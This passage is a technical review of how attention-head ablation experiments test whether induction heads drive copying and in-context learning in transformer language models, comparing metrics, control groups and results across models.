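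Blocking an attention link prevents the head from using it for any purpose. In many few-shot prompts, a colon comes before each answer, so the induction links from the last colon lead to the earlier answers. Blocking these links stops the head from attending to any of those answers, whether it would have copied one or used them to identify the task.

### Zeroing one head and not a mixture

An ablation can remove the wrong thing if the code mistakenly edits a head's 64 places after the multiplication by $W_O$ instead of before it. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by $W_O$ to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Each head has its own 64 places in the list before the multiplication, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

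Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that $W_O$ converts them to $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 3z_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1, the layer outputs (3, 4). Removing the first head means setting $z_1$ to 0, which gives (1, 3). Setting the first number of (3, 4) to 0 instead gives (0, 4), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program. The program's hook, a function that changes a model's internal values while it runs, acted on the layer's output after the multiplication by $W_O$. Huang wrote a corrected version that acted on the input to $W_O$, then ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete the second copy of a list of four common words, so the model should predict w4 after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2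 w3".

The two versions gave almost unrelated results. The correlation between their estimates of each head's effect was 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects in one version did not overlap with the top five in the other. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap in the top five.

The wrong version still damages the model and produces a ranking of heads, so the results may look reasonable. To catch the mistake, Huang's code checks that the hook sets only the chosen head's 64 numbers to zero and that the original predictions return when the hook is off. Setting the head's rows of $W_O$ to zero would have the same effect as the correct hook.

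### Why accuracy can hide an effect

Before ablation, GPT-2 small completed 99.5 percent of Huang's word lists correctly but solved none of the simple addition problems. Accuracy on the addition problems was already 0 percent, so it could not show any damage from ablation. Accuracy on the word lists could fall, but only if ablation made another token more likely than the correct one.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer. On the word lists it averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. If ablating a head lowered this to 29 percent, the log-probability would fall by about 0.4 nats, but the model would still give the correct answer as long as every other token stayed below 29 percent, so accuracy would not change.

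Log-probability can also hide an effect when the correct token's probability is close to 1. If that probability falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, the log-probability changes by only 0.009 nats. But if nearly all the remaining probability is on one other token, the logit difference between the two falls by 2.3. This could easily happen with repeated text, which many models predict almost perfectly.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one. General damage to the model can increase this difference by making the wrong answer less likely, so they also recommend checking each answer separately to see which one changed. They advise calculating several measures, but trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

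### Random heads and heads from the same layers

Removing any group of heads may do some harm, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing random heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found that zeroing five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by 6 percent on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered it by 41 percent, a clearly greater drop. A drop of 10 percent would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of random heads.

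Huang chose five heads for a similar comparison, using 100 word lists to find the heads with the largest effects out of 144 and another 100 to measure those effects again. If the same lists had been used for both steps, some of the chosen heads would have looked important partly by luck. The ranking of all 144 heads was very similar on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

On the new examples, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random groups of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 groups with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five, which averaged 0.051. None had as large an effect as the selected heads. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, where the selected heads averaged 0.586 nats and the two kinds of control averaged 0.080 and 0.054.

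Yin and Steinhardt split their data by task as well as by example. They used 26 of their 37 few-shot tasks to identify function-vector heads, and the other 11, along with eight new ones, to measure the effects of ablation. This is a stricter test than Huang's, because ablating a head that matters for only one kind of task would have little effect on most of the held-out tasks. Choosing heads by prefix-matching score is already independent of the tasks, since the score is computed on random tokens.

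All of Huang's figures are averages over heads that the program removed one at a time. It measured each head once and then averaged different sets of five, so the 1,000 control groups took almost no extra computation. This shortcut doesn't work when researchers remove a whole group at once, because the joint effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Each control group then needs its own run, and studies of large models use far fewer, such as the three in Crosbie and Shutova's study.

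Matching the layers matters because heads at different depths do different things, and ablating heads in an early layer can affect every later layer. If Crosbie and Shutova ablated three induction heads in layer 24, their control also removed three random heads from layer 24. But exact matching is impossible if the tested group contains most of the heads in a layer.

Wang ran into this problem with Pythia-2.8B when testing a group of 443 heads whose weights suggested that they were closely connected. Removing the group eliminated 97.1 percent of the model's gain from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. Removing a layer-matched control group eliminated 90.5 percent, but half of the control heads had to come from the tested group. When Wang instead drew the same number of heads only from outside the tested group, without matching layers, removing them eliminated 2.9 percent.

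The controls cast more serious doubt on the result in GPT-Neo-125M. Removing Wang's group of 32 heads eliminated the whole gain, but removing a layer-matched control set that shared only two heads with the group eliminated 97.1 percent of it. Even a control set with none of the group's heads eliminated 63.5 percent. Without these comparisons, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the group was responsible for copying. Wang treats this model as a caveat and does not count it as evidence.

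### Tasks that the heads should not affect

Random controls can show that some heads matter more than others, but not that they matter specifically for one task, because ablating them might impair the model on almost everything. To check this, researchers also measure performance on a task that the heads are not supposed to affect.

Huang compared the effect on copying with the effect on addition problems. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, and the effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger. For random groups of heads, the difference between the two tasks averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that in about 8 percent of the groups it was at least as large as for the selected heads (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples of each task. The selected heads still had a much larger effect on copying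 than the random groups did, but the difference between the two tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274.

In GPT-2 small, the selected heads clearly affect copying, but there is no good evidence that they affect it more than they affect other tasks. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference was 0.492 nats, which no random group matched.

The addition problems are not an ideal comparison because GPT-2 small can't solve them even when intact. A lower log-probability after ablation may mean only that the model has become less likely to write a number after an equals sign. A task the model can do without copying would give a clearer result.

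Sometimes the damage is so broad that it shows little about what a head does. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they removed heads they had linked to trivia questions, the model's scores on three mathematics tests and a science test fell to zero. Removing heads they had linked to reasoning did much less harm, lowering one mathematics score from 30.0 to 26.6. It seems unlikely that the model solves mathematics problems by recalling trivia, so the ablation probably broke something the model needs for any text.

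An ablation is more informative when it damages one ability and leaves others intact. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), mean-ablating 32 heads that copy individual tokens led three models to paraphrase passages instead of repeating them word for word. The models could still write text with the right meaning, so the ablation had not simply broken them.

### A head can matter for copying without being an induction head

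Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small are heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11, where layer 0 is the first layer. Huang selected them by the effect of ablating them, did not report their prefix-matching scores, and did not claim that they perform induction.

The three heads in layer 0 cannot be induction heads of the usual kind, because there is no earlier layer to contain a previous-token head. Wang ranked the same model's heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. The top five, none of which is on Huang's list, were in the middle layers: heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6, and heads 2 and 10 in layer 7.

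A head in the first two layers could affect copying in other ways. It might pass on information about the previous token, help later layers recognise words, or write a constant that later layers depend on. Huang used only zero ablation, which would remove such a constant, and acknowledges that mean ablation or resampling would have been a useful check.

A head is therefore not necessarily an induction head just because ablating it has a large effect on copying. To test whether induction heads matter, researchers need to select heads by their induction scores before ablating them.

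### Removing one head or several

Even a good single-head test can miss an important head if another head does the same job. Suppose two induction heads each add 4 to the logit of "sat", the correct next word, and ablating both would put "ran", the only other candidate, ahead by 3. Ablating just one would still leave "sat" ahead by 1, so the model's top prediction would not change.

| Heads left in place | Lead of "sat" in logits | Probability of "sat" | Prediction |
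|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99.3% | Correct |
| Either one | 1 | 73.1% | Correct |
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% | Wrong |

Either head alone is enough for the model to answer correctly. A researcher who removed each head separately would see no change in accuracy and might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would make the model fail every time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that in such cases a component's importance depends on which other components are present.

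The size of the joint effect of removing two heads depends on the measure. Removing either head alone lowers the logit by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the effects add up. Log-probability falls by 0.31 nats when either head is removed and by 3.04 nats when both are, which is about five times the sum of the separate effects. The softmax alone can produce this excess, so a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects doesn't prove that either head changes its behaviour when the other is removed.

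Sometimes the second head does change, compensating for the loss of the first. Suppose it normally adds nothing to the logit of "sat", but adds 3 when the first head is missing. If the first head was contributing 4, removing it lowers the logit by only 1. Researchers cannot measure the first head's full contribution from the model's final predictions unless they also remove or freeze the second head. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete, and cite an estimate of about 70 percent from earlier work. Wang's results suggest that it also occurs among induction heads.

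When two heads depend on each other, adding up the effects of removing each one separately counts the same damage twice. For example, if an induction head relies on a single previous-token head, removing either one stops the induction head from finding the right token, and removing both does no further harm to induction.

Researchers can look for redundancy by removing progressively more heads and measuring performance each time. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 percent of each model's heads, starting with the highest scores, and compared the results with those from removing equal numbers of random heads. If performance stays level at first and then falls much faster than it does with random heads, several of the removed heads may have had the same function. But larger groups also contain more heads with low scores or additional functions, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test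 without removing the top function-vector heads.

Testing every head separately also takes a lot of compute. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations, each on 10,000 texts, and did so only for their small models. They estimate that the compute needed to test every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times larger would need about 21 times as much. Testing every pair of heads would take far more, since Llama-3-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads and more than 520,000 pairs.

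Researchers who study large models usually remove the highest-scoring heads as a group rather than one at a time. This prevents heads in the group from compensating for one another, but a low-scoring head outside the group could still partly compensate for their removal.

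## Ablating induction heads in small transformers

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning began with small transformers. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from these models one at a time and considered the ablations their strongest evidence.

### Twelve models tested throughout training

Olsson and colleagues trained twelve models with one to six layers. Six had only attention layers, and the other six also had MLPs. Each attention layer had 12 heads, so the models had between 12 and 72 heads. Training covered about 10 billion tokens, during which the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each model.

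For each ablation, the researchers set one head's output to zero, kept the attention patterns from a run of the intact model, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The twelve models have 504 heads in total, so most of the more than 50,000 ablations tested the same heads at different points in training. The researchers ablated every head in turn, so they could compare each model's induction heads with its other heads.

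Olsson and colleagues tested heads throughout training because in-context learning appears abruptly. In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 nats during a short period they call the phase change. In the small models, this happened between about 1 and 3 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and never went through the phase change.

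The researchers measured how each ablation changed the token-loss difference and whether it undid the phase change. For the second measure, they picked one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They recorded how much the loss on each token changed during the phase change in a vector, and scaled it to unit length to get $d$. They then recorded how much ablating head $h$ changed each of these losses in a vector $a_h$, and computed $d \cdot a_h$. A negative result means removing the head tends to reverse what the model learned in the phase change.

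They illustrate the phase change with the opening of *Harry Potter*. The model got better at predicting "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Suppose the entries of $d$ for these two tokens are −0.8 and 0.6, and ablating a head changes their losses by 0.4 and −0.3. The dot product is −0.32 − 0.18 = −0.5, so the ablation makes the model behave more as it did before the phase change.

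### Results with and without MLPs

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating these heads also tended to reverse the phase change, so their scores largely agreed with the effects of ablation in these models.

The models with MLPs gave similar results, but Olsson and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion from them. Using their own judgement, they rated the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning separately from the evidence that these heads account for most of it.

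| Claim | Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Ablations | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | None |
| Induction heads contribute | All evidence | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Ablations | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
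| They account for most of it | All evidence | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Why contributions nearly add up without MLPs

In an attention-only model, the logits are the sum of one term that depends only on the current token and other terms that pass through attention heads. Only the latter can use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. If the attention patterns are frozen, ablating a head removes only the terms that pass through it.

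The effects of ablating heads separately still don't add up exactly to the effect of ablating them together. The normalisation before the logits rescales the sum, and the loss is not a linear function of the logits. Some terms also pass through two heads, because a later head can copy what an earlier one wrote. Suppose two heads contribute 2 and 3 to a logit on their own, and a path through both contributes another 0.5. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 2.5, and removing the second lowers it by 3.5. These effects add up to 6, but removing both heads lowers the logit by only 5.5.

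Elhage and colleagues had already checked how much these shared paths matter in a two-layer model. They froze the attention patterns and ran the model several times, first with no head output in the residual stream, then allowing paths through one head, and finally paths through two. The last step changed the loss only slightly, so counting shared paths twice would make little difference in that model. They suspected that such paths might matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

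A head's contribution is harder to define in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues give the example of an MLP that uses information from two heads but works reasonably well with either one. In-context learning can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs, in which case there may be no single correct way to determine how much each contributes.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the effects of removing attention heads and MLPs in eight small open models. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the head with the highest induction score reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. Across the eight models, removing the MLP had an effect similar to or larger than that of removing the head. An MLP in Pythia-70M has about 16 times as many parameters as a single head, so removing it is a much bigger intervention. Even so, the result makes it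 difficult to attribute copying to the head alone.

### Exceptions in the small models

Olsson and colleagues list several results that they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning measure from ablating the others. In the second half of training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as undoing the phase change. Attention-only models otherwise provide the clearest evidence for induction heads. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects of ablation were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models.

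Oddly, ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge or the context.

In a text that mentions the "United States" several times, an intact model can predict "States" at the first mention because it learned the phrase during training. If an ablation damages that knowledge, the first mention becomes harder to predict, but an induction head can still copy "States" at later mentions. The loss therefore rises more on early tokens than on late ones, and the token-loss difference grows even though the model has become worse overall. An increase after ablation does not mean that the head was impairing in-context learning.

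### When several induction heads do the same job

Small models form redundant induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer on an artificial task. Each prompt contained two images with arbitrary labels, then one of the images again, and the model had to supply its label.

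The intact model was right 99.99 percent of the time. Ablating the strongest induction head lowered its accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and ablating any other second-layer head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then ablated every second-layer head except one. The model reached 98 percent accuracy when they kept the strongest head, and it also did well with several of the others.

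Each head's score was its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. The score correlated well with the accuracy that the head achieved alone, but it was a poor guide to what the model lost without the head.

Olsson and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy, so they were less likely to miss redundant heads. Any overlap among the induction heads would probably have made the result for attention-only models look weaker than it was.

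### How complete the simple description is

The ablations show that small models depend on induction heads, but they do not show that the simple induction rule explains everything these heads do. When Adam Scherlis replaced the induction head's attention pattern with matching rules, the one-token and two-token rules together recovered only about 75 percent of the loss difference, and the rest depended on attention that neither rule described.

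The previous-token head matched its description almost perfectly. When Scherlis made the head attend only to the previous token, the model recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating it.

Scherlis changed only where the induction head attended, so his figures don't show whether the head finds its targets the way Elhage and colleagues proposed. Redwood Research tested the whole mechanism in its *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. It replaced every input that should be irrelevant under the proposed mechanism with the corresponding input from another text. If the mechanism were complete, the loss would not change.

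They used a two-layer model with two induction heads and measured its loss after tokens where induction is often useful. Replacing both heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats. They then restored selected inputs and measured how much of this 0.053-nat increase disappeared.

| Information from the real text that the induction heads could use | Increase in loss removed |
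|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the simple two-head mechanism | 35% |
| Also the current and previous tokens as processed by all first-layer heads, using attention from another text | 62% |
| Also one more preceding token when finding a match | 76% |
| Also the real attention of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |

The simple mechanism did better when the researchers tested its parts separately. Restricting only the values removed 90 percent of the increase, restricting only the keys 79 percent, and restricting only the queries 51 percent. The queries did worst because they depended on more than the current token. These percentages are not exact shares of what the heads do, because inputs from another text can push a head toward wrong predictions. The 35 percent may therefore understate how much the simple mechanism contributes.

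In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on a two-layer model but measured the error on every token, so that gains on some tokens could not cancel losses on others. The simple mechanism explained 28.2 percent of the induction heads' effect. Allowing more inputs from the first layer and matches of up to three tokens raised this to 55.2 percent.

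Part of the remainder came from what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". One of the two heads also promoted earlier tokens that were likely to recur, regardless of the token before them. In an article about a musician named Batiste, for example, his name is likely to appear again even after a word that has not preceded it before. Including parroting raised the explained share to 73.5 percent. Ablating this head therefore removes two ways of using context, so not all of the resulting damage is evidence for induction.

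The simple description is thus a good account of the previous-token head and a useful but incomplete account of the induction head. *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that researchers should not use the two-head mechanism to explain heads in large models when it is already incomplete in two-layer models. The essay does not settle whether the mechanism is mostly right but lacks details, or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

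### No ablations in the large models

Olsson and colleagues also studied six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but ran no ablations on them. Their case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models rests on correlations, examples and similarities to the small models.

The main correlation is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. More than 75 percent of the final in-context learning developed during the phase change, but induction heads do not necessarily provide that whole share. The researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could not time the changes precisely. Both changes might also have had a common cause. If the phase change is when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, the model could develop other useful mechanisms at the same time. Olsson and colleagues considered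 this the most compelling alternative explanation, since large models have more heads for such mechanisms.

Their examples show that heads with high induction scores can do more than copy. One such head, in the 13-billion-parameter model, had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69. They tested it on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From each colon, the head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Without ablations, though, examples like this one and the translation head don't show how much the model relies on these heads.

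The token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats both in models with two layers and in the model with 13 billion parameters, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems that small and large models learn from context in the same way. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens of a text, which the token-loss difference leaves out because it starts at the 50th token. Even if induction heads produced the whole 0.4 nats in every model, they might not explain why large models make better use of a short context.

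Later researchers ablated induction heads in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in three other models, and finds that removing induction heads does more harm as the text gets longer.

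## Whether ablation stops the copying of repeated text

The most direct test of the prefix-matching score is to remove the highest-scoring heads and check whether the model can still copy random tokens. The score and the test use almost the same input, so high-scoring heads should affect this task if they affect any. Removing five of them eliminates more than half of the benefit of seeing a block of random tokens a second time in some models, but less than 5 percent in others.

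### The fall in loss from the first copy to the second

Wang measured copying on sequences made of a start token, 128 random tokens and then the same 128 tokens again. A model has no way to predict the first copy, but it can predict the second by repeating the first. The induction gain is the difference between the average losses on the two copies:

$$G = \bar{\ell}_{\text{first}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{second}}$$

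GPT-2 small has an average loss of 12.61 nats on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 nats. Its loss on the first copy is higher than the 10.8 nats that guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give, because it was trained to predict ordinary text. On the second copy, it typically assigns the right token a probability of about 81 percent.

Wang reports the share of the gain that an ablation eliminates, $1 - G_{\text{ablated}}/G_{\text{intact}}$. An ablation could reduce the gain by making the second copy harder to predict or the first copy easier, so it is important to check the two losses separately. When Wang removed induction heads, nearly all the change came from the loss on the second copy.

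### Removing the five highest-scoring heads

Wang ranked the heads of six models by how strongly they attended to the correct target in the second copy, then mean-ablated the top five using averages from repeated sequences of the same kind.

| Model | Heads in model | Second-copy loss, intact | Second-copy loss without the five heads | Share of gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% |
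| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 0.42 | 9.11 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% |

In GPT-2 small, the score clearly identified heads that matter for copying. Removing five random heads from the same layers reduced the gain by a median of 0.5 percent and at most 1.4 percent. Removing the induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, so the ablation did little general damage to the model.

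The small percentages for GPT-2 medium and large can make the effect of ablation look smaller than it is. In GPT-2 large, the typical probability of the right token fell from about 79 percent to 55 percent, so the model could still copy, but noticeably less reliably. The percentages are small because the gain in these models is more than 12 nats, and a change of a few tenths of a nat is a small fraction of that.

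The large percentages are also ambiguous because they are based on average loss. After the ablation, GPT-2 small had an average loss of 7.65 nats on the second copy. The model could have given every correct token a probability of about 0.05 percent, or it could have copied 40 percent of the tokens as well as before and gained nothing from the repeat on the other 60 percent. In the second case, it would still be a fairly good copier.

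Pythia-160M is an odd case because it could hardly copy even before ablation. Its loss fell from 24.55 nats on the first copy to 7.33 nats on the second, but at that level it still typically gave the right token a probability of less than 0.1 percent. The 60 percent figure is the share of this drop in loss that ablation removed.

### Removing a larger community of heads

The larger groups that Wang removed came from a map of the connections between heads. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang computed how well the directions that the earlier head writes to match the directions that the later head reads from:

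$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the earlier head's output matrix, $R$ is one of the later head's input matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later head reads none of the earlier head's output. Wang linked the pairs with unusually high $C$ and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities with many links inside them. A link shows that one head could pass information to another, but not that it does so on a given text.

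In GPT-2 small, this gave five communities, one of which had 30 heads and contained all five induction heads. The weights determined the community's boundary, but Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads, so the selection still depended partly on the behavioural score.

| Model | Heads in community | Gain destroyed without the community | Without the community, but with its top induction heads left in | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
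|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 72.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 102.0% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 100.5% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100 percent means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. Each control figure is the median of five random sets of heads. The size-matched sets contain no heads from the community, but the layer-matched sets had to include some in GPT-2 large, GPT-Neo and Pythia-2.8B.

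The evidence is clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where removing the community nearly stopped copying and removing random heads had almost no effect. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the ablation damaged much more than the model's ability to copy.

In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as removing the community. Wang connects this fragility to the model's residual stream, where one dimension accounts for 43 percent of the variance. Deleting two random dimensions destroyed 60 to 98 percent of the gain in this model, but 3 percent or less in six others. The controls in the table match the whole community, so they do not measure how much damage removing five random heads would do. Because copying breaks so easily in GPT-Neo, the 63.7 percent for its five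 induction heads is weak evidence that those heads are special.

Ablation can stop nearly all copying without removing any heads. Wang selected two directions in the residual stream because many heads use them and they encode position more than token identity. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 percent of the gain on repeated text in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so these deletions are poor evidence about copying in particular.

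### Why the other heads in the community matter

In GPT-2 small, removing all 25 community heads outside the top five destroyed a surprisingly large share of the gain, 72.9 percent. One of the 25, head 11 in layer 4, is a previous-token head with strong connections to all five induction heads. Removing it alone destroyed 1.9 percent of the gain, and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5 percent.

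Wang interprets this as redundancy, which fits how these 25 heads interact. Several of them can probably record the previous token, so the induction heads would still attend to the right tokens unless all of those heads were ablated.

It is less clear that the 25 heads are backups for the five induction heads. Removing the five destroyed 60.8 percent of the gain and removing the 25 destroyed 72.9 percent. Together, these losses add up to far more than the 94.7 percent destroyed by removing all 30. If the two groups worked in parallel and replaced one another, their separate losses would tend to add up to less than the joint loss. We would expect the overlap if many of the 25 supply information that the five need. The 25 may also act as backups, since some copying continued when either group was removed.

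GPT-2 medium looks more like replacement. The top five heads accounted for 4.7 percent on their own and the rest of the community for 75.4 percent, but together they accounted for 93.4 percent. The top five therefore contributed much more when the rest of the community was missing.

MLPs also contribute. Wang ranked neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, by how strongly their outputs match what the induction heads read. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1 percent, but removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons from the same layers.

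### Removing progressively more heads

Bajaj and colleagues removed between one and 300 heads from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. As controls, they removed random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores.

Their first test gave the model 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list, averaged over 5,000 shuffles. In the base version of Gemma, this probability was 7.1 percent. It fell to 5.3 percent when they removed 20 induction heads and to 0.2 percent when they removed 30. Removing 30 random heads instead lowered it to 2.2 percent.

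This test is a poor measure of copying in several of the other models because they hardly copied even with all their heads intact. The base version of Llama gave the next word a probability of 0.1 percent, less than the 0.2 percent it would get from an even choice among the 500 words. This may reflect a sensible prediction rather than an inability to copy, since a single repeated word is weak evidence that the rest of the list will repeat. Removing random heads often made copying more likely, and Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally counteract it.

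The results for the largest ablations need checking. In three of the base models, the figures for 150 and 250 random heads are identical to five decimal places, and so are those for 200 and 300. Such matches would be very unlikely if the larger sets really removed 100 more heads.

Copying helps the model much more in their second test, serial recall. The prompt contains ten lists of 14 letters. The first nine lists each appear twice, and the model has to reproduce the tenth. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often the model followed one recalled letter with the letter that came next in the original list.

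| Heads removed | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: induction / random | Qwen2.5-7B: induction / random | Llama-3.1-8B: induction / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.50 |

Removing ten induction heads from the instruction-tuned Qwen model had no effect, but removing 50 left it unable to recall the list in order. It still recalled the list in order perfectly when 50 random heads were removed instead. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, removing 50 induction heads lowered the score for in-order recall from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing random heads lowered it to 0.90.

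Removing 100 random heads also ruins recall in both Qwen models, so the comparison at that count can't isolate the effect of induction heads. Results for the base version of Llama are less orderly throughout. It did slightly worse without 25 random heads than without 25 induction heads, and results varied so much between prompts that small differences mean little. Removing induction heads impairs ordered copying in these models, but the random-head control shows that the effect is specific to induction heads over only a limited range of head counts.

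The high-scoring heads that matter also seem to be spread through the network. In the 500-word test, removing induction heads from only the top or only the bottom half of the layers did less damage than removing the same number from all layers.

### Removing every induction head

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, identified induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models by prefix matching and set the outputs of all of them to zero. They repeated the experiment with the same number of heads that were not induction heads.

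Their task is harder than plain repetition. They arrange eight random tokens in four different orders to make four blocks, then repeat the blocks many times in shuffled sequence. With three tokens, the blocks might be "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Here "c" is followed by "a" in the second block but by "b" in the third, so the model has to identify which block it is in. In a more complex version, the blocks form larger repeating patterns.

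Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens at chance level. The model with 3 billion parameters did much worse, but still better than chance. The control ablations had small or negligible effects.

The two smaller models performed at chance, which suggests that they lost more than the ability to tell the blocks apart. With four orders, a token has at most four successors within the blocks. A model that could still copy any one of them would be right at least about a quarter of the time, while a random guess among eight tokens would be right an eighth of the time. Even crude copying therefore seems to have stopped, although a test on plain repeats would show this more directly.

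The result for the largest model could mean that some of its copying heads scored too low for the researchers to include them, that other heads compensated, or that the model has another way to solve the task. Saanum and colleagues do not state how many heads they removed, so this ablation is hard to compare with the removal of five or 50 heads in other models.

### Heads that tell an induction head which match to use

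Saanum and colleagues removed two kinds of heads. Some in early layers attended to earlier successors regardless of the block, while others in later layers learned to attend more to the successor from the right kind of block. The prefix-matching test does not distinguish between the two kinds.

The same difference appears in ordinary text. In one prompt, the writer mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then says that seeing the Alamo made them realise how much they liked "San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio", while one in layer 2 attended about equally to both names.

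To find out where the later heads get this information, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether the current block had the same order as the previous one. They call a head "context-matching" if its output contains this information. Some of these heads attend to the token just before the current one, like ordinary previous-token heads, and others attend to several preceding tokens.

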